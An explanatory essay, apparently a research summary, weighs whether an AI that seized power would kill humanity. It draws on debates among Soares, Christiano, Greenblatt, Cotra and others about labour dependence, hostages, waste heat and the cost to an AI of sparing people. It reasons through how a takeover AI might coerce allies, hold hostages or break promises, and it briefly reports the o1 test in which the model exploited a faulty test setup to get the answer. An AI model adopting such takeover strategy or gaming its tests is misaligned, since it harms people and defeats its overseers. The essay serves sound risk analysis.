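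Soares saw a similar disagreement between himself and Christiano. He did not expect long fights over resources, and he suspected they differed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI can do this within days, there is little time for failed attempts or a long war, so the number of deaths depends mostly on the AI's goals. Many people could die if it takes years, even if the AI would prefer to spare them.

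## Practical reasons for a takeover AI to keep humans alive

An AI that had seized power and cared nothing about people might still find them useful. It might need their labour or knowledge, want them as allies or hostages, or hesitate to kill them because it could never undo that. These reasons would protect people only while they were more useful to the AI than anything it could replace them with.

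### Work that robots cannot yet do

Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations, mine ores, make chips and repair cables. An AI that still depended on this work would destroy itself by killing everyone, according to AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI). The chips last only about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few important companies at each step.

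Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would die too. She thought this might happen within five years, and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expected it to take longer. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), he gave AIs less than a 10% chance of becoming self-sufficient within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

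Lee's doubts are mostly about robot bodies. He said robots can't yet match the touch and precision of human hands, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a worker who lasts for decades. Even once a good enough robot existed, he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years to make the 100 million or more needed. Cotra thought robots were probably limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware, so smarter AI could make existing designs far more useful. A very advanced AI might also skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves.

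Some of the work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will probably train AI to do these jobs because automating them is profitable. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also start from the textbooks and improve by trial and error. AI Impacts thinks an AI would risk its future by relying on skills it had never tested, and that people would fairly easily notice it practising chip-making. After a takeover, though, the AI could practise openly and keep the engineers alive until it had learned what they knew.

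An AI could still need some human workers long after it could do without most of them. Lee agreed that it could run a society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo describes a similar step, in which superintelligences use phones to coach unskilled workers through construction jobs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that AI will direct human workers before fully autonomous robot factories arrive. Once those factories could maintain themselves and their supplies, the AI would no longer need human labour.

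Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. If the number were 50 million, and each worker needed five other people to feed, house and care for them, the AI would have a use for 300 million people, which is less than 4% of humanity. The need for labour is therefore a strong reason not to kill everyone but a much weaker reason not to kill most people. It might still protect more than 4%, because a pandemic or a nuclear war would also kill engineers the AI needed and could ruin the power grid. It would protect fewer people if the AI had a vaccine for the workers it needed.

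How much an AI would need people also depends on when it takes over. An AI that seized power next year would have few useful robots, so it would need many human workers. Mass killing might help it win, but would also kill people whose work it needed afterwards. In Shulman's late version of a takeover, robots and automated factories already exist, and the AI might need nobody from the first day.

### Comparative advantage

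Some people think humans would stay useful even to an AI that did every job better. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage would keep people in work. This is David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

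| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Sylvania then swaps 15 hot dogs for 30 buns, so both countries have 30 buns and 30 hot dogs. Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five.

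The trade works because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both, and here the price is 2.

But Freedonia might gain more by seizing Sylvania than by trading with it. Suppose Freedonia could copy its own workers at will, as an AI can copy itself, and put the copies to work in Sylvania. Trade would have saved Freedonia one hour. In the 45 hours that the Sylvanians would have worked, the copies could make about 52 hot dogs and 52 buns, and Freedonia could keep them all.

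Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans arriving in the Americas. They could gain by trading with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth at least as much to them as its inhabitants' labour. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) adds that Ricardo's theory assumes each side can refuse to trade and live on its own. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want to divide the work efficiently between the two countries. But whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted, because their alternative to working for him would be death.

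Even without a conquest, a person's work might be worth less than their food. Suppose a field can either feed one worker, who produces goods worth 3 to the AI, or hold solar panels that power machines producing goods worth 100. The AI loses 97 by leaving the worker the field, even though she still has a comparative advantage in something. *On comparative advantage and AGI* draws the same distinction between having useful work to do and earning enough from it to live.

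One commenter on the essay about horses replied that an AI's time would be valuable, so it might do something better and leave minor jobs to humans. Another answered that AIs can copy themselves to do more jobs at once, and that supervising people could take more effort than their work was worth. This commenter asked at what price anyone should let a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

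### Horses, cows and ants

Machines replaced working horses. According to a comment under the same essay, the US horse population fell from around 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to about 6.65 million. The recovery is little comfort, because horses no longer survive by being economically useful. As Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?*, the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. A population can also shrink without slaughter if owners breed fewer animals, and an AI could let its human workers grow old without replacing them.

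The best reply to the horse comparison is Maxwell Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025). He argues that engines beat horses by roughly the same factor at every job, whereas AI might be a thousand times as productive as a person at one job and only twice as productive at another, which leaves room for humans to specialise. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors to produce more, and that people will own the AIs and spend much of the profit on things that other people make.

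Tabarrok was writing about wages, and a takeover would end human ownership of AI. People might still specialise and use better tools, but Tabarrok accepts that the price of what they make could fall by more than their productivity rises. People would also still need land and energy that the AI might want for other uses.

Cows have stayed useful for much longer than horses. Soares thinks people keep them partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow, and he expects cow numbers to fall if people learn to grow meat in laboratories. He argues that a capable enough AI could similarly turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone it wouldn't have to pay. Usefulness may also protect a population without protecting its members, as with beef cattle, most of which farmers slaughter young.

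*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful and compares humans to bees, which people could probably wipe out but protect because they pollinate crops. That reason holds only until someone finds a better way to pollinate, and an AI that could design its own workers might find a better alternative to humans quite soon.

An AI could talk to humans, so they could take on jobs or move out of its way. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) thinks it is misleading to claim that an AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. She argues that ants could do many useful jobs if people could explain the work and the payment to them. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, probably less than a human cleaner would charge. If people could talk to ants, they could also ask them to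 leave a house instead of killing them.

Grace accepts that humans might eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans, though she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while. Her argument is a good reply to the claim that the weaker side must be useless. But builders who could talk to ants would still want the land under the nest. They might ask the ants to move instead of killing them, but the ants would have nowhere to go if the builders wanted all the land.

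### Allies, hostages and promises

During a takeover and for some time afterwards, an AI might need people to guard its data centres and pass on its orders. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies for a transitional period. Soldiers who had agreed to serve it might change sides if it began killing their families, and workers might go on strike or damage machines. AI Impacts thinks an AI would have much more difficulty persuading or coercing everyone it needs in a worldwide supply chain than a small group it had chosen.

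This human leverage would shrink as the AI learned to do more of the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy and the state in this way even without a sudden takeover. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it might find enough willing defectors or coerce enough workers to keep itself running. Its allies would only have to believe that it would spare them, whether or not it intended to. It would stop needing allies once it had enough robots to guard its machines and control the survivors.

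An AI might also hold people hostage. If a few governments still had nuclear weapons, it could try to deter an attack by threatening to kill the people under its control. The threat would require living hostages, so the AI would have a reason to keep most of them alive, though it might kill some to make the threat believable. The hostages would lose their value once nobody who cared about them could harm the AI or offer it anything. They might remain valuable for longer if another AI or an alien civilisation would trade for them, but Soares considers it plausible that the AI would then store scans of their brains instead of keeping them alive.

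An AI's interest in a reputation for keeping promises could protect people while it still had opponents. Suppose one country surrenders because the AI promises to spare its population, while ten others keep fighting. If the AI breaks its promise, it gains 1 unit of resources, but each of the other ten countries fights harder and takes an extra 0.5 units to defeat. It would lose 5 units to gain 1, so it should keep its word. But once the last country had surrendered, the AI would lose nothing by breaking its promise. If the last country foresaw this, it might refuse to surrender, and the AI would then have less reason to keep its earlier promises. A good reputation might matter for longer if other powerful AIs were deciding whether to make deals with it.

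### Curiosity and caution

An AI can't easily undo the extermination of humanity, so it might spare people in case it later found a use for them. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) speaks directly to a future AI, especially an unfriendly one, and gives it practical reasons to spare humanity. The LessWrong post *An appeal to AI superintelligence* also argues that keeping the option open is valuable.

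An AI might keep humans alive even if they were very unlikely to be useful to it. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that living humans would later bring it a benefit worth a thousandth of its resources, keeping them alive would be worth a billionth of its resources. Whether it spared them would then depend on how much it had to give up to do so.

But a few people would keep the option open almost as well as 8 billion would. *An appeal to AI superintelligence: reasons not to preserve (most of) humanity*, a reply to the original appeal, accepts that some of the arguments justify keeping some humans, though far fewer than are alive today. An AI might also want to study the species that created it, but a few thousand people would probably be enough for that. It might not need any living people if it had stored enough genomes and brain scans to recreate them later. A commenter under the original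 appeal also worried that arguments of this kind might persuade an AI to keep people alive without giving them lives worth living.

### How a delay changes the forecasts

The AI's need for workers and allies would probably delay mass killing, perhaps for decades, but would not prevent it for good. The AI could keep people alive indefinitely out of caution or curiosity, or as hostages if someone outside its control cared about them. But these reasons might protect very few people.

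A delay in killing people can greatly change a forecast with a ten-year window. A hypothetical 100 takeovers in 2026 can illustrate this, all by AIs that would kill everyone as soon as they could manage without people. More than 50 of these takeovers would cause extinction by 2036 if Cotra is right about when AI will become self-sufficient, but fewer than 10 would do so even by 2046 if Lee is right. Over the 300 years that Greenblatt allows, the total would probably approach 100 on Cotra's view and 80 to 90 on Lee's. But Cotra and Lee were forecasting ordinary technological progress. An AI that ruled the world might become self-sufficient sooner by directing much of the economy towards building robots, while a destructive war could set it back by years.

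The need for human labour should have a smaller effect on Christiano's 2023 estimate. His ten years begin when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so by then the AI would mainly have to build and install enough machines. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt such technology within a couple of years after it becomes capable enough. If she is right, an AI that took over after that point would probably stop needing human workers well before the ten years ended. The need for labour protects people more in the earlier takeovers that Christiano warned about in 2026.

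A long delay before the killing would also reduce the share of living people whom the AI killed, even if it eventually caused extinction. If the AI needed human workers for 50 years, roughly half of the people alive at the takeover would die of natural causes first. Keeping a small group for study would prevent extinction, even if the AI killed nearly everyone else.

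## What it would cost an AI to spare humanity

Once an AI had enough robots to do without people, it would keep people alive only if it had a motive that outweighed whatever it gave up by sparing them. Researchers on both sides of the debate think a patient AI would give up very little, but they also think an AI with no motive to spare people would probably kill everyone anyway.

### Death as a side effect

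Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Greenblatt thinks people would often survive a takeover, but in his essay for Redwood Research he too expects everyone to die if the AIs have effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive. Christiano also thinks that industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. However, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he considers complete indifference a less likely cause of death than fighting between AIs, violence by a weak AI, or an AI with goals that conflict with human survival.

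Waste heat is the simplest way this could happen. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much it would warm a planet:

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

Here T is the planet's temperature without waste heat, Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of the sunlight and A is the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects. For Earth, T is about 288 kelvin (15°C), S is about 1,361 watts per square metre and A is about 0.3. Humanity's waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree.

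At 1,000 times today's energy use, the formula gives about 11°C of warming. At 10,000 times, Earth's average temperature would be about 95°C. The real warming would probably be greater, because hotter air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and the formula doesn't account for changes in the atmosphere. Balbi and Lingam find that a planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year. If AI-run industry doubled its energy use every year, it would reach 1,000 times today's level in ten years and 10,000 times in a little over thirteen.

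An AI could produce less extra heat by using solar panels on the ground, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. But it would have to cover fields and forests with panels, and it could never collect more than the sunlight that reaches the planet.

Soares adds that an AI could burn the biosphere for fuel. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. That is around 30 years of humanity's present energy use, so it could help an AI that had only just taken over. It would add almost nothing for an AI that had built collectors around the Sun, which emits that much energy in about a twenty-thousandth of a second. However, Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could use both sources. It would burn the biosphere whenever doing so released more energy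 than it took.

Finally, an AI could surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors. Soares expects this to freeze the Earth. It might not, because the collectors would give off their heat as infrared radiation, some of which would reach the Earth. But plants can't live on infrared, so most life would still die.

If the collectors were near Earth's orbit or beyond it, the planet could overheat instead. A complete swarm near Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140°C, according to a calculation by the physicist Ian Marius Peters reported in Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?*. Peters's paper on this research, *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), found that a partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth is could collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. People could survive that, but an indifferent AI would have no reason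 to choose a design that let them. Christiano thinks a ruined climate is a more plausible and more important danger than a Dyson sphere.

A commenter under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight objected that killing people for their atoms would rarely be worthwhile, because people would fight back, other AIs might come to distrust the killer, and the same atoms are easy to find elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument against hunting people down for raw materials, but an AI that overheated the Earth would kill people without having to attack them.

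### Why an AI would expand that far

An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would do none of this, but Yudkowsky argues that at least one AI would want far more. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer or ageing, and he thinks training AI to solve such hard problems also makes it more persistent.

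His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test system. The model found another fault that let it start the program and make it print the answer. This is good evidence that training can make a model persist at a given task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want all of the Sun's energy.

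Yudkowsky also argues, more theoretically, that an AI with a hundred goals would want more energy if it helped with even one of them. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get its work done.

Greenblatt allows that some AIs might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change. But if several AIs had some power, he thinks at least one would probably expand unless they all agreed not to or the others fought it. This argument doesn't apply if a single AI has all the power, since the outcome then depends on what it wants. But an AI that wanted little would have less reason to take over, so those that do are probably more ambitious than most. Greenblatt also thinks an AI that expanded slowly might still kill people through its other activities, so the possibility of slow expansion makes only a small difference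 to his estimates.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky was replying to people who think AI will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He accepts that Earth's share of the sunlight is tiny. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, sunlight is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc with an area of πr². Its share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = r² / (4d²)

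With r = 6,371 km and d = 149.6 million km, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or slightly less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares it to the same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which is about $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it.

The comparison shows that an AI's ability to spare humanity by giving up very little is not in itself a reason for it to do so. An AI that gives no weight to human survival would rather have all of the Sun's light than 99.99999995% of it. But the comparison does not show that an AI would be this indifferent. Yudkowsky said in a follow-up that he was refuting only the argument from the size of the solar system, and that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to.

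An AI would spare humanity if the largest share of its resources it would give up to keep humans alive (w) is greater than the share it would have to give up (c). If w is zero, the AI would not spare them, however small c is. But if w is even one millionth, the AI would be willing to give up more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Several commenters thought Arnault was a bad example. He has given roughly $100 million to charity, so anyone who guessed that he would spend some of his fortune on other people would have been right. Others replied that he chose those causes himself, and a stranger could not count on benefiting. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before he had bought three billion things, which is far fewer than the number of possible things he could buy.

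A better objection is that Arnault could not afford to give $77 to all 8 billion people, which would come to $616 billion. An AI would have only one Earth to spare, so Arnault's refusal is a poor guide to what it would do. One commenter replied that other groups might also have a claim, since an AI might feel it owed just as much to all the earlier AI models. These arguments are about what an AI would want, which can't be determined from the amount of resources it would give up by sparing humanity.

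Half a billionth is also only a rough estimate of the sunlight the AI would give up. It could be too low, because collectors further out than Earth would send waste heat back towards it, and the AI would have to shade or cool the planet. It could also be too high, because people do not need all of Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky points out that 8 billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, run on 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

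### Why a delay costs more than sunlight

Earth's sunlight would hardly matter to an AI that planned to settle other galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that a civilisation could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, with a combined power of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth's sunlight is around 5 parts in 10³⁰ of that.

Lost time would matter far more, because the expansion of the universe is carrying other galaxies out of reach. According to Ord, each year of delay puts about three more beyond reach for good. The reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year.

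Sparing humans could delay an AI because its industry might grow fastest if it filled the Earth with factories and ignored the heat they produced. To keep the planet habitable, the AI would have to limit its industry there and move into space sooner, which might be slower at first. Suppose this held its industry back by a month, after which it grew as fast as it would have otherwise. The delay would not make the AI's industry permanently smaller, but its first probes to other galaxies would leave a month late, and it would lose the galaxies that had moved out of reach in that month.

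In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that sparing humans would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year", and that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing them. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that it would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Neither gives a model for the length of the delay.

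However, Ord's figure makes it possible to check whether delays of this length would really cost so little:

- A one-month delay costs 1/12 of one part in 5 billion, which is one part in 60 billion.
- A one-year delay costs one part in 5 billion.
- A delay would have to last five years to cost a billionth.
- A delay of about two days would cost a trillionth.

Christiano and Greenblatt are therefore right about how little an AI would lose by sparing humanity if their estimate of the delay is even roughly right. If the delay were 1,000 times longer than a month, or about 83 years, the loss would still be less than two parts in 100 million.

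Ord's figure leaves out the starlight that goes unused while the AI waits. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so a year of sunlight is also about one part in 5 billion of what is left. Most stars will last longer than the Sun, so including this starlight should at most roughly double the total loss. The figure also assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The yearly loss is almost the same for ships travelling at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

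An AI might even lose nothing by sparing humanity. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that humanity need not rush to reach other galaxies, because each year of delay puts only a tiny share of them out of reach. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster by even one part in 5 billion. A patient AI might reach the same conclusion and spend decades improving its probes before launching any. It could then limit its industry on Earth during those decades without delaying the launch.

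### Uploads, shelters and an intact Earth

An AI with a very weak motive to spare people might choose whichever way of sparing them takes the fewest resources. The table below gives Greenblatt's rough estimates of the resources required, along with the length of delay that would lose the same amount on Ord's figures.

| What the AI preserves | Share of its long-run resources | Delay with the same cost |
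|---|---|---|
| People as uploads | About a trillionth, possibly less | About 2 days |
| Living people in shelters | More than uploads, less than an intact Earth | No separate estimate |
| An Earth that people can still live on | Probably less than a billionth | Less than 5 years |

Uploading people would take the fewest resources because uploads don't need a habitable planet. But the AI would have to develop the scanning technology before its industry made the Earth uninhabitable, or store people's brains until it could scan them. Greenblatt would count many of the uploaded people as dead if they had not agreed to be uploaded.

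Shelters would take much more energy than human bodies use, because growing food under lamps is inefficient. If 1% of the electricity became food, each person would need about 10 kilowatts for food alone. For 8 billion people, this comes to 80 trillion watts, about four times humanity's present energy use. That is only about two ten-trillionths of the Sun's output, but supplying it would be an enormous project for an AI that had just taken over, so the AI might have to slow its expansion until it could build the shelters.

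Sheltering a few people would be much easier. On the same assumption, producing food for 5,000 people would take 50 megawatts, about the output of a small power station. If the AI cared only about preserving the species, it could prevent extinction with almost no delay and still let nearly everyone die.

Leaving Earth intact would mean giving up the most resources, partly because the AI could use the planet as building material. Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. The partial sphere of solar panels that Peters describes would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon to collect just 4% of the Sun's power, so an AI that used similar panels could run short of material in this solar system. Sparing Earth might then noticeably slow the AI's early growth, even though one planet is a negligible share of the matter in 20 billion galaxies.

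A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay drew a similar distinction between caring a little and caring enough. An AI that cared slightly about a person might be willing to pay one dollar for their survival, but not what it would cost to leave the Earth intact or build a habitat in space, and so the person would still die.

### When the price jumps

All of these costs are for an AI that values a galaxy it will reach in billions of years about as much as one it could have today. An impatient AI would lose far more from a delay. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, it values anything it will get in a year at 1/1.1 of what the same thing is worth to it now. A one-month delay therefore reduces the value of everything it expects to gain by

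1 − 1.1^(−1/12) ≈ 0.008

This is about 0.8%, or roughly eight million times a billionth. The next table gives the loss at several discount rates.

| Discount rate per year | Loss from a one-month delay | Loss from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (only the lost galaxies count) | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 part in 1.2 million | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 part in 1,200 | 1 part in 100 |
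| 10% | 1 part in 126 | 1 part in 11 |

Greenblatt thinks a very weak motive to spare humans might fail if a month's delay loses the AI much more than one millionth of what it values. A discount rate of only 0.0012% a year makes a month's delay lose it that much, and ordinary interest rates are thousands of times higher. Even at 0.0012%, the AI would value something a million years away at only about six millionths of what it would be worth now. An AI that wants distant galaxies must therefore be almost perfectly patient, and it would lose very little by sparing humans. An AI that is even slightly impatient mostly wants what it can have soon, so it would lose much more from a month's delay.

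Other preferences can, in the same way, increase how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity. Christiano suggests that an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Keeping the planet habitable would then mean giving up much of what it wanted, however many other planets it had. Competition between AIs could also mean that any one of them would lose a lot from a short delay.

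However, the most impatient AIs are less likely to take over. As Greenblatt points out, they have less to gain from power that comes later, and more reason to accept a deal with humans now. If a takeover would take ten years, an AI that discounted the future at 50% a year would value the result at less than 2% of what it would be worth today. At 10% a year, it would still value the result at 39%, so a takeover could easily be worthwhile. That AI would accept a month's delay to keep people alive only if it was willing to give up about 0.8% of everything. It might still upload them if that took only two days, which would mean giving up about 0.05%.

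An AI might also be willing to give up some resources to spare humanity but never act on it. People and organisations rarely act on very minor wishes unrelated to their main work, because doing so takes more effort than the result is worth to them. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at acting on such wishes, and he considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely. He estimates a chance of around 20% that a small motive to spare humanity would not be enough, because of neglect, impatience or competition between AIs.

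## Whether an AI would care slightly about human survival

A patient AI would give up very little by sparing humanity, so even a very weak wish for people to survive could be enough to keep them alive. Christiano and Soares argued in 2023 about whether an AI would have such a wish, first in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* and then at greater length under another of his posts. Christiano thought nobody could justify near-certainty that an AI would care nothing about humans. Soares thought an AI might well care about something like humans, but in a way that would leave actual humans dead or ruined.

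### Christiano's argument

Christiano was writing about a narrow kind of kindness, a willingness to spend some resources on helping weak creatures that already exist get what they want. Soares renamed it "pseudokindness" because the ordinary word suggests too much. A landowner would show it by giving up a little money so that the particular cows on the land could live as they like, but not by keeping cows because they look pretty in a field.

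The argument has four steps:

1. An AI could gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans.
2. Humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has observed, and they spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want.
3. Human values are a jumble of many different concerns, and an AI's values may be too. The more separate concerns an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one of them is some care for existing creatures.
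4. Evolution and AI training put hardly any pressure on a mind to lose a concern that takes so little.

Christiano concluded that someone might reasonably put the chance that an AI would care slightly about human survival at 50%, or even somewhat lower, but not close to zero. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to such care. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humanity.

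The second step is easy to check roughly. The world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a millionth of that is about $100 million. The RSPCA, a single British animal charity, spends more than that. A trillionth is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity would pay far more for purposes such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

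People spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, and one commenter thought this made humans a discouraging example. Christiano thinks people kill cows because they gain a lot from it, and would not do so for an arbitrarily small gain. An AI that only wanted resources would gain almost nothing by killing humans. This is a good reply as long as the AI has no stronger wish that conflicts with human survival, and Christiano says he is arguing only against complete indifference.

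The millionth is also an average over billions of people. Another commenter pointed out that humanity has produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that people are often kind only to their own group. A single AI that seized power might resemble one person more than humanity as a whole, so the average could be a poor guide to how much it would care about people.

The third step depends on how independent an AI's concerns are. If it has n independent concerns, and each has a probability p of being some care for existing creatures, the chance that it has at least one such concern is

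1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI had 1,000 independent concerns, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of including some care for human survival, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. But if the concerns all had the same origin, so that either all or none of them included such care, the chance would be only 0.1%. Messy values therefore help humans, but we can't calculate how much because nobody knows how many independent concerns an AI would have.

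Messy values could also include small concerns that are bad for people. An AI might slightly prefer to make the Earth more beautiful, or to maximise its economic output, and kill everyone in the process. One commenter asked why an AI that was one trillionth kind would not also be one trillionth cruel. Christiano agreed that an AI's preferences about humans could conflict with what humans want. But he thought training was much less likely than evolution to produce spite, because an AI gains nothing from spite during training.

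### Whether human kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky thinks people became kind through a series of accidents. Early humans needed to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, and used empathy to predict what others would do. They were not clever enough to track debts and family ties exactly, so evolution gave them a rough tendency to be kind, which extended to strangers and animals. Christiano understood him to mean that aliens might have a 5% chance of turning out kind and AI systems practically none.

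Christiano replied that AI has influences of its own that could make it kind. Developers train it to do what people like and to imitate human writing, and people always expect it to behave kindly. He also saw no reason to think that the accidents of human history were unusually favourable to kindness. If about ten unrelated features each made people a little kinder, other minds would probably have some features that did the same. Kindness would also vary less from one kind of mind to another than if it depended on a single feature. With ten independent features of similar size, the relative variation would be about a third as large (1/√10 ≈ 0.32).

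That calculation works better for aliens than for AI. The features on Yudkowsky's list mostly come from being a social animal, so an AI could easily lack nearly all of them at once. One reader came to think that kind aliens were somewhat more likely than 5%, but still thought AI systems were unlikely to be kind. For AI, Christiano has to rely more on the effects of training, which are uncertain because a system can learn to behave kindly without wanting anything good for the people it serves.

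Another objection is that a single example, humans, proves little. Christiano thought the case against kindness was even weaker, because it rests on a guess about what minds in general are like. In Soares's summary, Christiano starts from about a 50% chance of kindness, because the one known case turned out kind, and thinks the peculiarities of human history might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

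It would be a mistake to predict that AI would enjoy art just because humans do, and people might be making the same mistake when they ask whether it would be kind. Christiano thought that humans had not chosen this question to suit themselves, because any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, whatever the species itself was like. Soares thought this argument could work for a simple form of care, such as granting wishes within a budget. He was much more doubtful that an AI would treat people well in the way that humans intuitively mean it.

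### Whether training or reflection would remove it

Christiano found one argument against AI kindness compelling. Evolution shaped people's instincts before they became very intelligent, and has had little effect since. If it had continued, people might have lost their kindness wherever it didn't help them reproduce. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so it might lose its kindness in a similar way.

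Christiano doubted that training would usually remove kindness, because it does so only if being kind makes the AI do worse at its tasks. An AI that answers questions for the public probably does better by being kind, but one that spent years learning to win simulated wars might not. He agreed that an AI would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability.

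Competition could have a similar effect after training. If AIs build new AIs over many generations, the ones best at seizing resources will spread, and any slight concern for humans might disappear. Greenblatt replied that an AI that mostly wanted long-term power could do whatever was necessary to compete and still keep a small concern for humans. It could act on that concern once its position was secure, if any humans were still alive.

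Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought an AI might begin with some concern for people and lose it through reflection. People once made offerings to the spirits that they believed made their crops grow. They stopped because they no longer believed in the spirits, not because they had become crueller. Habryka expected that ideas such as "preferences" and "weak agents" would seem just as confused to a superintelligence. It might still want to be kind, but to some ideal version of a human instead of the people who were alive. He thought he might come to a similar view if he reflected long enough.

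Christiano did not believe that humans would lose 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures if they had time to reflect. Greenblatt thought Habryka was implying that humans, on reflection, would let humanity die out to free its resources for something else, and found this implausible. Habryka replied that this missed his point. He said that caring about others involves many messy details, and he expected different minds to settle them in very different ways.

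The comparison with spirits is a weak reason to expect the AI to stop caring, because spirits do not exist and humans do. Understanding people better might strengthen an AI's concern for them, just as some people treat animals better after learning that animals feel pain. Habryka's argument is stronger as a reason for uncertainty, since nobody has seen a mind think about its values for the equivalent of thousands of years.

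### Caring in the wrong way

Soares's main reply was that slight care would probably be the wrong kind of care. He accepted that people would have a decent chance of enjoying their future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But "preferences" could mean what people ask for today, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want if they were wiser and better informed. Soares asked what an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would do, and whether it would let the baby grow up.

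An AI that simply granted wishes could be very dangerous. Soares imagined one that gave wishes to everyone, where only the most careful people used theirs without killing or ruining themselves.

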